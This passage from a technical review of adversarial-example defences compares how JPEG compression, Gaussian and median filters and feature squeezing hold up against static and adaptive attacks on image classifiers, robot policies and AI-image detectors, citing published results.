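| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Accuracy on clean images was 58%. In one example with a perturbation size of 1/255, OverFeat labelled a lizard "agama" with probability 0.99 before the attack and "rock crab" with probability 0.93 after it. JPEG compression brought the probability of "agama" back up to 0.96. At 10/255, JPEG restored little accuracy, although Dziugaite and colleagues judged even these perturbations barely visible to an untrained eye.

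To test whether any extra noise would disrupt the delicate perturbations, the researchers recorded how JPEG had changed each attacked image, shuffled those changes randomly among the colour values, and added them to the attacked image. The shuffled noise had the same size and range of values as the real JPEG changes. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy was 23% with JPEG and 7% with the shuffled noise. JPEG's benefit therefore depended on where it made its changes and in which direction.

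Dziugaite and colleagues hypothesized that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and they called this part the data subspace. A classifier learns to behave sensibly there, but training places little constraint on its behavior elsewhere, and adversarial images may exploit this. Nobody knows how to project an image onto the data subspace. But ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so the set of JPEG images contains its photographs, and recompression might serve as a rough projection.

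The recovery at 1/255 and the failure of shuffled noise fit the idea that JPEG acts as a projection, but other results do not. A good projection would have returned the probability of the original label to its level for compressed clean images, and JPEG did not do this even at 1/255. A projection onto a flat subspace would also remove a perpendicular perturbation of any length, whereas JPEG removed only small ones. Rounding explains this better, because JPEG images form a grid of points, one quantization step apart in each coefficient, and a large enough perturbation moves the image to a different point.

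Dziugaite and colleagues suggested examining the cosine coefficients of adversarial images. The thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* later tested attacks that change these coefficients directly. Attacks on medium frequencies often succeeded most for a given visible difference, especially when the defender used JPEG.

### Stronger compression against larger perturbations

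A defender can lower the quality setting to remove larger perturbations. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the Inception v3 classifier. They set the compression strength by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match. Their four settings, from 31 down to 23 decibels, correspond to typical changes of about 7, 10, 14 and 18 colour steps per value. The table gives accuracy under static attacks:

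| Typical change made by JPEG | FGSM, 5/255 | FGSM, 10/255 | FGSM, 20/255 | Iterated FGSM, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 steps | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 steps | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 14 steps | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 18 steps | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

As the FGSM budget grew, the best setting moved from 10 steps to 14 and then 18, and the best accuracy fell from 50.2% to 36.1%. At budgets of 5/255 and 10/255, the best setting changed the image more than the attack did. This did not ruin the picture because the filter mostly removed fine detail.

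JPEG2000, which uses wavelets and needs no blocks, lost less accuracy than JPEG at extreme compression. With a perturbation of 5/255 and each format at its smallest file size, accuracy was 63.4% for JPEG2000 and 47.5% for JPEG. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) found that neural compression methods also outperform JPEG as a defence.

### Attacks that model JPEG

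An adaptive attacker cannot run FGSM or PGD directly through JPEG, because the output of the rounding step is constant between boundaries. The gradient there is zero, so it doesn't indicate how to change the image.

Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), replaced rounding with a smooth approximation:

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For the coefficient of 2 with a step size of 6, x is 0.33. True rounding gives 0 and the approximation gives 0.037, with a slope of 0.33. The slope rises to 0.75 as x approaches the boundary at 0.5, and the approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. The other steps of JPEG have usable gradients, so the attacker can treat the whole system as one network. Shin and Song used the approximation only to compute the attack, and measured the results with a real JPEG encoder.

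They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50, another standard classifier. One version of the attack modelled a single JPEG quality. Another combined the gradients of four systems, with JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25 and with no JPEG, giving more weight to the systems it was fooling least. The table shows accuracy under ten-step iterated FGSM:

| Budget and attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
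|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| 1/255, static | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| 1/255, modelling quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| 1/255, modelling all four | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| 3/255, static | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| 3/255, modelling quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| 3/255, modelling all four | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

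JPEG compression at quality 25 seemed to give almost complete protection against the static attack at 1/255, with accuracy only eight points below its level on clean images. An attack that modelled this compression reduced accuracy to 12.9% at the same perturbation size. At 3/255, an attack that modelled compression at quality 50 reduced accuracy at that setting from 30.4% to 0.6%.

Attacks designed for one JPEG quality worked poorly at others because the rounding boundaries change with the quality. In the example above, a coefficient of 3.1 rounds up to 6 when the step size is 6. At quality 50, the step size is 12, so the same coefficient rounds down to 0 and the perturbation is lost. Keeping the quality secret therefore gives a defender some protection, but the combined attack removed much of it.

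The difference was greater for targeted attacks. At a budget of 7/255, the static attack produced the chosen label on 99.2% of images without JPEG, but on only 0.1% at quality 25. The combined attack succeeded on 69.1% at that quality, and on 82.9% when the budget rose to 9/255. A defender who tested only the static attack would have concluded that JPEG stopped nearly all targeted attacks at both budgets.

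Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, added JPEG compression to a Carlini–Wagner attack, along with a search for the most effective quality to model. With one fixed quality, the attack succeeded on 66.4% of images at quality 80 but on only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at quality 90. With the search, it succeeded on 64–66% at all three qualities, but the average distortion nearly doubled.

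### Better approximations of rounding

The slope of Shin and Song's cubic formula is close to zero when a coefficient lies near a multiple of its step size, so the attack gets little information about that coefficient. The straight-through estimator, a simple case of BPDA, avoids this by rounding normally in the forward pass and using a slope of 1 in the backward pass.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the straight-through method to compute perturbations meant to hinder the use of photographs in deepfakes. Standard JPEG gave a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel, whereas the straight-through method gave a nonzero gradient at every pixel at qualities 50, 75 and 90. According to the paper, an optimiser without such gradients tends to put the perturbation into high frequencies, which JPEG removes.

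Other researchers have approximated rounding with a sum of sine waves, or replaced it with random noise as wide as one step, a method that *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) compares with its own. Low quality settings expose another problem: earlier versions also left out some of JPEG's limits, as *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023) explains. At quality 1, for example, JPEG multiplies the standard step sizes by 50, which would turn 16 into 800, but it caps every step at 255. Shin and Song's version has no cap, so its steps become far too large.

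*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that its differentiable version of JPEG matches real JPEG better than the best earlier version, by an average of 3.47 decibels across all qualities, which corresponds to an error about a third smaller. In the paper's example at quality 50, its version and Shin and Song's older one both matched real JPEG at about 43 decibels. At quality 1, Shin and Song's fell to 18 decibels while the new one stayed at 36. An attack that fails against very strong compression may therefore have failed because it modelled JPEG badly.

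### A patch that disrupts robots

Hoseong Tae and Jong-Seok Lee's *DRIFT* (August 2026) is an attack on robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is unrelated to the filter-based defence of the same name described earlier. The attacker places one printed patch on the robot's gripper, covering about 2% of the wrist camera's view. Tae and Lee optimised the patch with PGD and tested it in simulation on four groups of tasks. Without a filter, the patch made a policy called π₀ fail at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

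Tae and Lee limited how far the patch's colours could move from their starting values. The attack broke at most 8.2% of tasks when the limit was 0.05 (about 13/255) or lower, and 97% when it was 0.1 (about 26/255). A greyscale patch was harder to see against the gripper but needed a limit about twice as high.

Tae and Lee tested JPEG against the patch whose pixels could take any colour. At quality 75 and above, the attack broke 75–100% of tasks in two groups and 38–94% in a third. At quality 50 and below, it broke 0–12% in those three groups. In the fourth group, which contains longer tasks, the rate never fell below 16%, even at quality 10. Much of the patch's effect may have depended on fine detail, which JPEG rounds most coarsely, but Tae and Lee did not test this.

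When they included JPEG compression at quality 50 in the optimisation, the success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%. They conclude that JPEG is a useful mitigation but not a complete defence. The 28.7% is the result of one attack at one quality setting. Shin and Song's results suggest that a better-adapted attack could succeed considerably more often, although a single patch that must work in every frame is harder to adapt than a separate perturbation for each image.

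### Detectors of AI-generated images

Compression can also remove the evidence that a model needs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies three detectors that pass an image through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses the image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder usually rebuilds generated images more accurately than real photographs, so a low reconstruction error suggests a fake. The attacker perturbs a fake image with PGD to raise this error.

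Demchenko and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random fake image as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without compression, the attack generally lowered the detectors' scores to 0.5 or below at a perturbation size of 3/255 or 4/255.

They then compressed images attacked with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. JPEG at quality 90 improved detection slightly at every budget, but the harm from stronger compression outweighed the benefit, because these detectors rely heavily on fine detail, which JPEG removes along with the perturbation. The attack did not model JPEG, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

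### Compression before the attack

All these tests compress the image after the attack. On social media and messaging services, an attacker may instead start with an image that the service has already compressed. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied this order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. Their attacker perturbs the decompressed image, which then goes directly to the classifier, so JPEG compression cannot remove the perturbation.

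They argue that compression brings an image closer to the boundary between labels. To test this, they sampled points around 100 correctly classified images, with and without JPEG. As quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier gave the correct label at fewer of these points. Attacks on compressed images were also more successful. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset:

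| Attack | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the original | 42.1% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| FGSM after JPEG | 38.2% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| PGD on the original | 28.5% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD after JPEG | 22.1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is consistent but small, at most 6.4 percentage points. On six models trained to resist attacks, compression before PGD at 8/255 lowered accuracy by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points. Some of this loss may come from the compression itself, which reduces accuracy even without an attack. The effect appears much larger in the paper's ImageNet results, where ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM falls from 15.5% to 1.5%, but the paper's listed default settings give the attack a budget of 0.01 without JPEG and 0.02 with it.

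The mathematical argument is also weaker than the measurements. Evans and colleagues derive a maximum safe distance from an assumed limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change, but such a limit guarantees a minimum safe distance, because a small perturbation cannot change the scores enough to cross a decision boundary.

JPEG compression applied after the perturbation can also help an attacker. It did so in Sitawarin and colleagues' untargeted label-only tests when the attacker knew about the compression. Rounding may contribute, because a small change that crosses a rounding boundary becomes a full quantization step before it reaches the classifier.

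## Gaussian and median filters

Gaussian and median filters are standard tools for removing noise from photographs. Both work on each colour channel separately, replacing each pixel with a value computed from its neighbourhood, usually a square of 3×3 or 5×5 pixels. A Gaussian filter uses a weighted average of the neighbourhood, while a median filter uses the middle value. A perturbation's shape and size both affect whether it survives filtering, and the two filters let different shapes through.

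### Averages and middle values

Along a single row of pixels, a simple Gaussian filter gives three neighbours the weights 1, 2 and 1 and divides the total by 4. If an attack adds +8 and −8 to alternate pixels, the filter computes (8 − 2×8 + 8)/4 = 0 and the change disappears. A change of ±80 would cancel just as completely. For a wave λ pixels long, the share of its height that remains is

½(1 + cos(2π/λ))

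The Gaussian filter removes a two-pixel wave completely, but keeps 50% of the height of a four-pixel wave and about 85% of an eight-pixel wave's. It leaves a uniform shift unchanged. The share it keeps doesn't depend on the wave's height, so an attacker can make up for the loss by doubling the height of a four-pixel wave or making an eight-pixel wave 17% higher.

The 3×3 version applies the same weights across and then down, so the centre pixel counts for 4/16 of the result, each side neighbour for 2/16 and each corner for 1/16. Suppose an attacker raises the centre of this patch from 100 to 180:

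| 100 | 102 | 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 180 | 100 |
| 101 | 103 | 98 |

The Gaussian filter returns 120.5 instead of 100.5, so a quarter of the change remains. The median filter sorts the nine values and returns the fifth, which is 101 instead of 100. Raising the pixel to 255 would not change the median filter's output any further.

A median filter yields once five of the nine pixels move together. On a flat grey area, the two filters have these effects:

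| Change | After Gaussian 3×3 | After median 3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel raised by 80 | 20 at that pixel, 5 to 10 at its neighbours | Gone |
| Checkerboard of +8 and −8 | Gone | Unchanged |
| Line one pixel wide, +8 | 4 on the line, 2 on either side | Gone |
| Line two pixels wide, +8 | 6 on the line, 2 on either side | Unchanged |
| Whole area, +8 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The checkerboard survives the median filter because each pixel has the same value as its four diagonal neighbours, which makes five out of nine.

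The pixels in a 3×3 window of a photograph rarely all have the same value. Where the nine values are far apart, a small perturbation does not change their order, so the median filter selects the same pixel and passes that pixel's change in full. The filter therefore also has a usable gradient, which is 1 for the selected pixel and 0 for the other eight. Backpropagation through a Gaussian filter blurs the gradient. An adaptive attacker can therefore run PGD through either filter without BPDA. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that its adaptive attack on a median filter needed no more distortion than an attack on the undefended model.

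Smoothing can also reduce clean accuracy. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, tested a filter that suppressed waves shorter than about 4.6 pixels. It lowered the clean accuracy of Inception v3 from 95.6% to 85.5%, a larger loss than JPEG caused at quality 23. Median filters can be less harmful. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry that placed one in front of several adversarially trained models (models trained on attacked images) and reports no loss of clean accuracy. It suggests that ImageNet may already contain many median-filtered photographs.

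### Three photographs and three norms

In *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, Thang and Matsui (2020) compared Gaussian and median filters. They photographed a vending machine, a keyboard and a computer mouse, and attacked Inception v3 with static, targeted versions of FGSM that repeated the step up to 500 times. The target label for the vending machine was "street sign". They made one attacked image per photograph under each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, then applied both filters with 3×3 and 5×5 windows.

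Without a filter, all nine attacked images gave the false label a probability of at least 0.999 and the true label a probability of 0. Each cell below gives the probability of the true label, then that of the false one:

| Photograph and attack | Gaussian 3×3 | Gaussian 5×5 | Median 3×3 | Median 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine, none | 0.558 / 0 | 0.517 / 0 | 0.881 / 0 | 0.857 / 0 |
| Vending machine, ℓ2 | 0.148 / 0.015 | 0.407 / 0.001 | 0.543 / 0.006 | 0.804 / 0 |
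| Vending machine, ℓ∞ | 0.031 / 0.157 | 0.066 / 0.002 | 0.053 / 0.005 | 0.064 / 0.001 |
| Keyboard, none | 0.767 / 0 | 0.661 / 0 | 0.761 / 0 | 0.400 / 0 |
| Keyboard, ℓ∞ | 0 / 0.977 | 0.132 / 0.010 | 0.139 / 0.107 | 0.267 / 0 |
| Mouse, none | 0.930 / 0 | 0.964 / 0 | 0.937 / 0 | 0.924 / 0 |
| Mouse, ℓ∞ | 0 / 0.995 | 0.014 / 0.013 | 0 / 0.900 | 0.218 / 0 |

The ℓ1 images were the easiest to repair. After any of the four filters, the true label had a probability of at least 0.451 and the false label at most 0.004. The ℓ∞ images were the hardest to repair. For the keyboard image, the false label had a probability of 0.977 after the 3×3 Gaussian filter but only 0.107 after the 3×3 median filter. For the mouse image, the false label persisted after both filters.

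Both 5×5 filters stopped every attack from producing the attacker's chosen label, whose probability never exceeded 0.013 after filtering, but they did not always restore the true label. On the ℓ∞ image of the vending machine, the 5×5 median filter cut the probability of the false label to 0.001 but left the true one at 0.064, compared with 0.857 for the unattacked photograph after the same filter. With the 5×5 Gaussian filter, the classifier ranked "tobacco shop" first, so an attacker who only wanted a wrong answer would have succeeded.

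The 5×5 median filter itself accounts for some of the missing probability. It lowered the keyboard probability of the unattacked image from 0.894 to 0.400, so the 0.267 it restored on the ℓ∞-attacked image is about two thirds of what was possible.

Thang and Matsui conclude that the ℓ∞ norm produces the strongest adversarial images, but a difference in perturbation size could also explain their results. They did not match the perturbations across norms or report their sizes, and they noticed that the ℓ∞ images looked worse than the others. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value in a 299×299 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 16, about fifty times the average that Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed on ImageNet. A fair comparison would give all three attacks the same ℓ2 length, or search for the smallest perturbation of each kind that survives each filter. It would also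 need many more than three photographs. The ranking might be different for an attacker who knew about the filter.

### Low-frequency attacks

An attacker who expects smoothing can build the perturbation from low-frequency patterns, which the filter barely weakens. Shaham and colleagues did this by removing from the gradient whatever the filter would remove from the image. The attacker replaces the gradient ∇ₓL with DDᵀ∇ₓL, where the columns of the matrix D are the wave patterns that the filter keeps, and then continues as in FGSM. Taking the sign afterwards turns smooth slopes into abrupt steps, which reintroduces some fine detail.

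Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how much such a restriction costs the attacker. They applied the cosine transform to the whole image, instead of to 8×8 blocks as in JPEG, and let a Carlini–Wagner attack change only the lowest frequencies. These are the results on an ImageNet classifier without a filter, with their mean squared errors converted into colour steps:

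| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Values the attack can set | Typical change per colour value | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 1.3 steps | 100% |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.1 steps | 100% |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 3.2 steps | 95.5% |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 3.2 steps | 56.0% |

With 1/64 of the usual degrees of freedom, the attack still succeeded on every image, and the norm of its perturbations was only about 60% larger. The shortest wavelength it could use was about 16 pixels. A 3×3 Gaussian filter preserves more than 92% of the amplitude of such a wave, even one that varies in both directions, so it would barely change these perturbations.

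Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested JPEG at quality 75 and a filter that reduces each colour value to 3 bits, but not blur or median filters. They used the label-only Boundary Attack and replaced its random noise with low-frequency noise. Without a filter, the median number of queries needed to reach a typical change of 8 colour steps fell from 4,020 to 1,128. With either filter, the ordinary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version reached about 8 steps on average, using no information about which filter was applied.

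### Smoothing in front of adversarially trained models

A smaller search space cannot explain why the low-frequency attack works better. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted an iterated FGSM attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, keeping the same number of values in all four cases (18.3% of the total in one setting). The low-frequency attack always did better than the other three.

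The experiments used the filters from the four best defences in a 2017 competition, each placed in front of an adversarially trained ImageNet model. The filters were a median filter, a trained denoiser, random resizing with padding, and a set of shifts, zooms and rotations. The attacks were static, with budgets of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. On average over the four filters, the low-frequency attack succeeded much more often than the unrestricted one. Against the denoiser, which had won the competition, the low-frequency attack succeeded as often as it did with no filter.

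Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training gave little protection against low-frequency perturbations either, leaving models roughly as vulnerable as an ordinary one. They suggest that training on attacked images had mostly covered higher frequencies. On the ordinary model, the low-frequency attack was weaker than the unrestricted one, so the restriction helps an attacker only when a defence blocks other perturbations.

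Restricting the attack to low frequencies also gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and so contain few low frequencies. At 8/255, the unrestricted attack made an adversarially trained model misclassify 54.6% of images, compared with 46.4% when the attack could use half the frequencies in each direction and 26.5% when it could use an eighth. The model misclassified 12.9% without any attack.

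Perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size can look very different, and smoother ones are easier to see. At 16/255, an unrestricted perturbation was hard to see, but those using 128 or fewer of the 299 frequencies in each direction were visible, although people could still recognise the objects. Guo, Frank and Weinberger used much smaller perturbations, at 2 to 3 steps per value, and judged them imperceptible.

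### Which frequencies matter

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that it was a mistake to infer from the early success of blur and JPEG that adversarial perturbations are mostly fine noise. They say the opposite test can't be run cleanly, because removing low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object. Instead, they measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most influenced the classifier's output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 models these were the high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the balance towards low ones. For ImageNet models, low and middle frequencies dominated even before adversarial training. The pattern held for a second network design and for ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes, so they attribute it to the dataset.

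*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes it to both the dataset and the model. It also found that CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations, which weakens the contrast with ImageNet. On either account, the harmful part of a perturbation may not be fine detail, so a smoothing filter may not remove it. Smoothing may still remove a static perturbation, as it did with the ℓ1 photographs, because that attacker had no reason to avoid high frequencies.

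### Stronger smoothing and unknown filters

Terzi, Carletti and Susto (2021), in *Improving Robustness with Image Filtering*, tried to remove texture more thoroughly. Their filter repeatedly merges neighbouring patches of similar colour and gives each merged patch its average colour, which leaves large shapes in place. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on images filtered at the medium setting below and attacked it using BPDA, with the identity function as the substitute for the filter:

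| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy, weak filter | Accuracy, medium filter | Accuracy, strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 85.1% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 74.5% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 18.3% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 4.4% | 21.2% |

At a budget of 1, the weak filter was still the best of the three. At budgets of 2 and above, the strong filter was best, but its clean accuracy was 11 points lower than the weak filter's. A budget of 2 is slightly more than the length of a full 8/255 perturbation on these images. The attacked images show that the attacker adapted by creating new patches or removing important ones instead of adding fine texture.

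Keeping the choice of filter secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations through a diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on eight other input filters. These included a 5×5 mean filter and a 5×5 Gaussian filter that first adds a little random noise. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same behind every filter. At a budget of 4/255, the untargeted attacks succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

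## Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used filters to detect attacks, whereas the filters described so far only clean up an image before it is classified. Their system classifies an image before and after filtering and rejects it if the two results differ too much. It caught most static attacks on three datasets, but other researchers soon evaded it. The dispute that followed was largely about how much the attackers had changed the images and whether changes of that size should count.

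### Reducing the number of colours

Xu and colleagues called their filters squeezers because each one turns many similar images into the same image. They used three kinds: median filters, non-local means and colour-depth reduction. Non-local means searches a large area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel, and averages them. Colour-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels, and a value x between 0 and 1 becomes

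round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1)

At a bit depth of 5, the levels are about 8 apart on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel value of 100 rounds to 98.7. A perturbation of 2 doesn't change the result, but a perturbation of 3 pushes the value past a rounding boundary, and it becomes 106.9. At 3 bits, the levels are about 36 apart. At 1 bit, every value below 0.5 on a 0–1 scale becomes 0 and the rest become 1.

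Reducing MNIST's handwritten digits to 1 bit lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.3%. Photographs need more colours, and even at 4 bits a CIFAR-10 classifier lost 1.7 percentage points of clean accuracy. Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), for example, compares its defences with 3-bit colour.

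Different squeezers stop different attacks. Reducing colour depth to 4 bits raised accuracy from 0% to 84% against a static Carlini–Wagner attack that made small changes to most of the values in CIFAR-10 images. The ℓ0 version of the attack made large changes to about 2% of pixels. Against that version, 4-bit colour raised accuracy only to 7%, while a 2×2 median filter raised it to 88%.

A squeezer used alone creates a new weakness. An attacker can send the 1-bit filter an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the filter turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed squeezers only as parts of a detector, which also classifies the unfiltered image and can compare the two results.

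### The detector

For each squeezer, the detector compares the class probabilities for the original image with those for the squeezed copy and adds up the differences:

score = Σ |pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(squeezed)|

This ℓ1 distance runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. The detector uses the largest score from any squeezer. With three classes, the calculation might look like this:

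| Copy of the image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | – |
| 5-bit colour | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2×2 median | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Non-local means | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The image's overall score is 1.50, and the detector rejects it if that is above a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using unattacked images alone, at a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. They then tested the detector on other images, using nine to eleven static attacks per dataset and counting only attacked images that had fooled the classifier:

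| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Squeezing hardly affects the classification of a clean digit, so the detector can reject an MNIST image over a tiny difference. Clean photographs often produce large differences, so they need a higher threshold. At the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, an image can pass even if squeezing changes its label. In the example, this would happen if the median copy gave "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.35, for a score of 1.10.

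On photographs, the detector did worst against FGSM, the simplest attack. It caught 20.8% of successful FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet, but it caught every successful image from the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers were suited to small perturbations, and FGSM's perturbations were about three times as large in ℓ2 norm as Carlini–Wagner's.

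Perturbation size alone cannot explain which adversarial images the detector catches. On CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM made smaller changes than the ℓ∞ version of Carlini–Wagner, in both ℓ2 (0.37 against 0.45) and ℓ∞ (0.008 against 0.012), yet the detector caught only 55% of the iterated FGSM images and 98% of the Carlini–Wagner images. Iterated FGSM keeps raising the loss through all its steps, so its images may end up further past the decision boundary than those of Carlini–Wagner, which only tries to make the wrong class lead by a fixed margin.

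Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, found that a 2×2 median filter reduced the targeted success rate of static Carlini–Wagner attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. They attributed this partly to the attacks being designed to change each image as little as possible. An attacker willing to change the image more could expect to succeed more often.

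### What each squeezer costs an adaptive attacker

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, Warren He and colleagues measured how much more an attacker must change an image to defeat colour-depth reduction. They used an untargeted, adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack that minimised the ℓ2 distance from the original image. Colour-depth reduction gives no useful gradient, so they ran the optimiser on the classifier without it. After each step, they checked whether the classifier mislabelled a colour-reduced copy of the current image. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

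To beat the detector, they combined the gradients for the original image and its median-filtered copy. They kept an image only if the classifier mislabelled it and its score, including the colour-reduced copy, was below 0.3076. The attack succeeded on every image in all the cases below, with these average ℓ2 distances:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
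| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 5×5 median | 0.61 | – |
| Detector with colour reduction and 2×2 median | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The 5×5 median filter more than halved the distance on MNIST, probably because it erases parts of thin pen strokes. Colour reduction accounted for most of the detector's effect on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, beating the whole detector took a smaller perturbation than beating colour reduction alone. An adversarial image that passes the detector must get similar predictions with and without colour reduction, so it will nearly always fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The search against colour reduction alone must therefore have missed smaller perturbations, and 0.945 overstates the perturbation needed to beat that filter. The images that beat the detector had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the unattacked originals.

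He and colleagues described all these distortions as small, but their size differs greatly between the two datasets. A distance of 4.76 spread evenly over a 28×28 digit changes each pixel by about 43 steps out of 255. A distance of 0.601 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by fewer than 3.

### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues reran the adaptive attack on their own MNIST classifier with their threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the one He and colleagues had used. Untargeted success fell to 68%. Targeted success was 44% when the target was the next digit up and 24% when it was the label the classifier ranked least likely. They did not retest the CIFAR-10 result because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack.

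Xu and colleagues objected mainly to the size of the changes. The attack could alter any pixel by any amount, and its successful untargeted images had an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.79. Xu and colleagues argued that such attacks often produce images that people would find unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they clipped every change to 0.3 (about 77/255), a common limit for MNIST, untargeted success fell to 1% and targeted success to zero.

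Clipping the perturbation to 0.3 is a weak test of what an attacker could do within that limit. The attack had minimised ℓ2, which allows large changes to a few pixels. If it raised a black pixel to 0.79, clipping lowers the pixel to 0.3, and the 1-bit filter turns it black again. An attack designed for the 0.3 limit would change different pixels, such as greys close to the filter's cutoff.

Xu and colleagues also tried making the detector unpredictable. Instead of always rounding at 0.5, they drew the 1-bit cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then adapted the attack by computing it against three cutoffs at once: 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. These are the success rates with no limit on the size of the changes:

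| Attack and detector | Untargeted | Next digit | Least likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Original attack, random cutoff | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Three-cutoff attack, random cutoff | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The three-cutoff attack recovered more than half of the untargeted success lost to randomness. When it targeted the least likely digit, it succeeded more often than the original attack had against the fixed detector. It needed larger changes, with an average untargeted ℓ2 distance of 3.63 instead of 2.80. The defenders considered many of the resulting images unrecognisable.

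### Stronger attacks that ignore the filter

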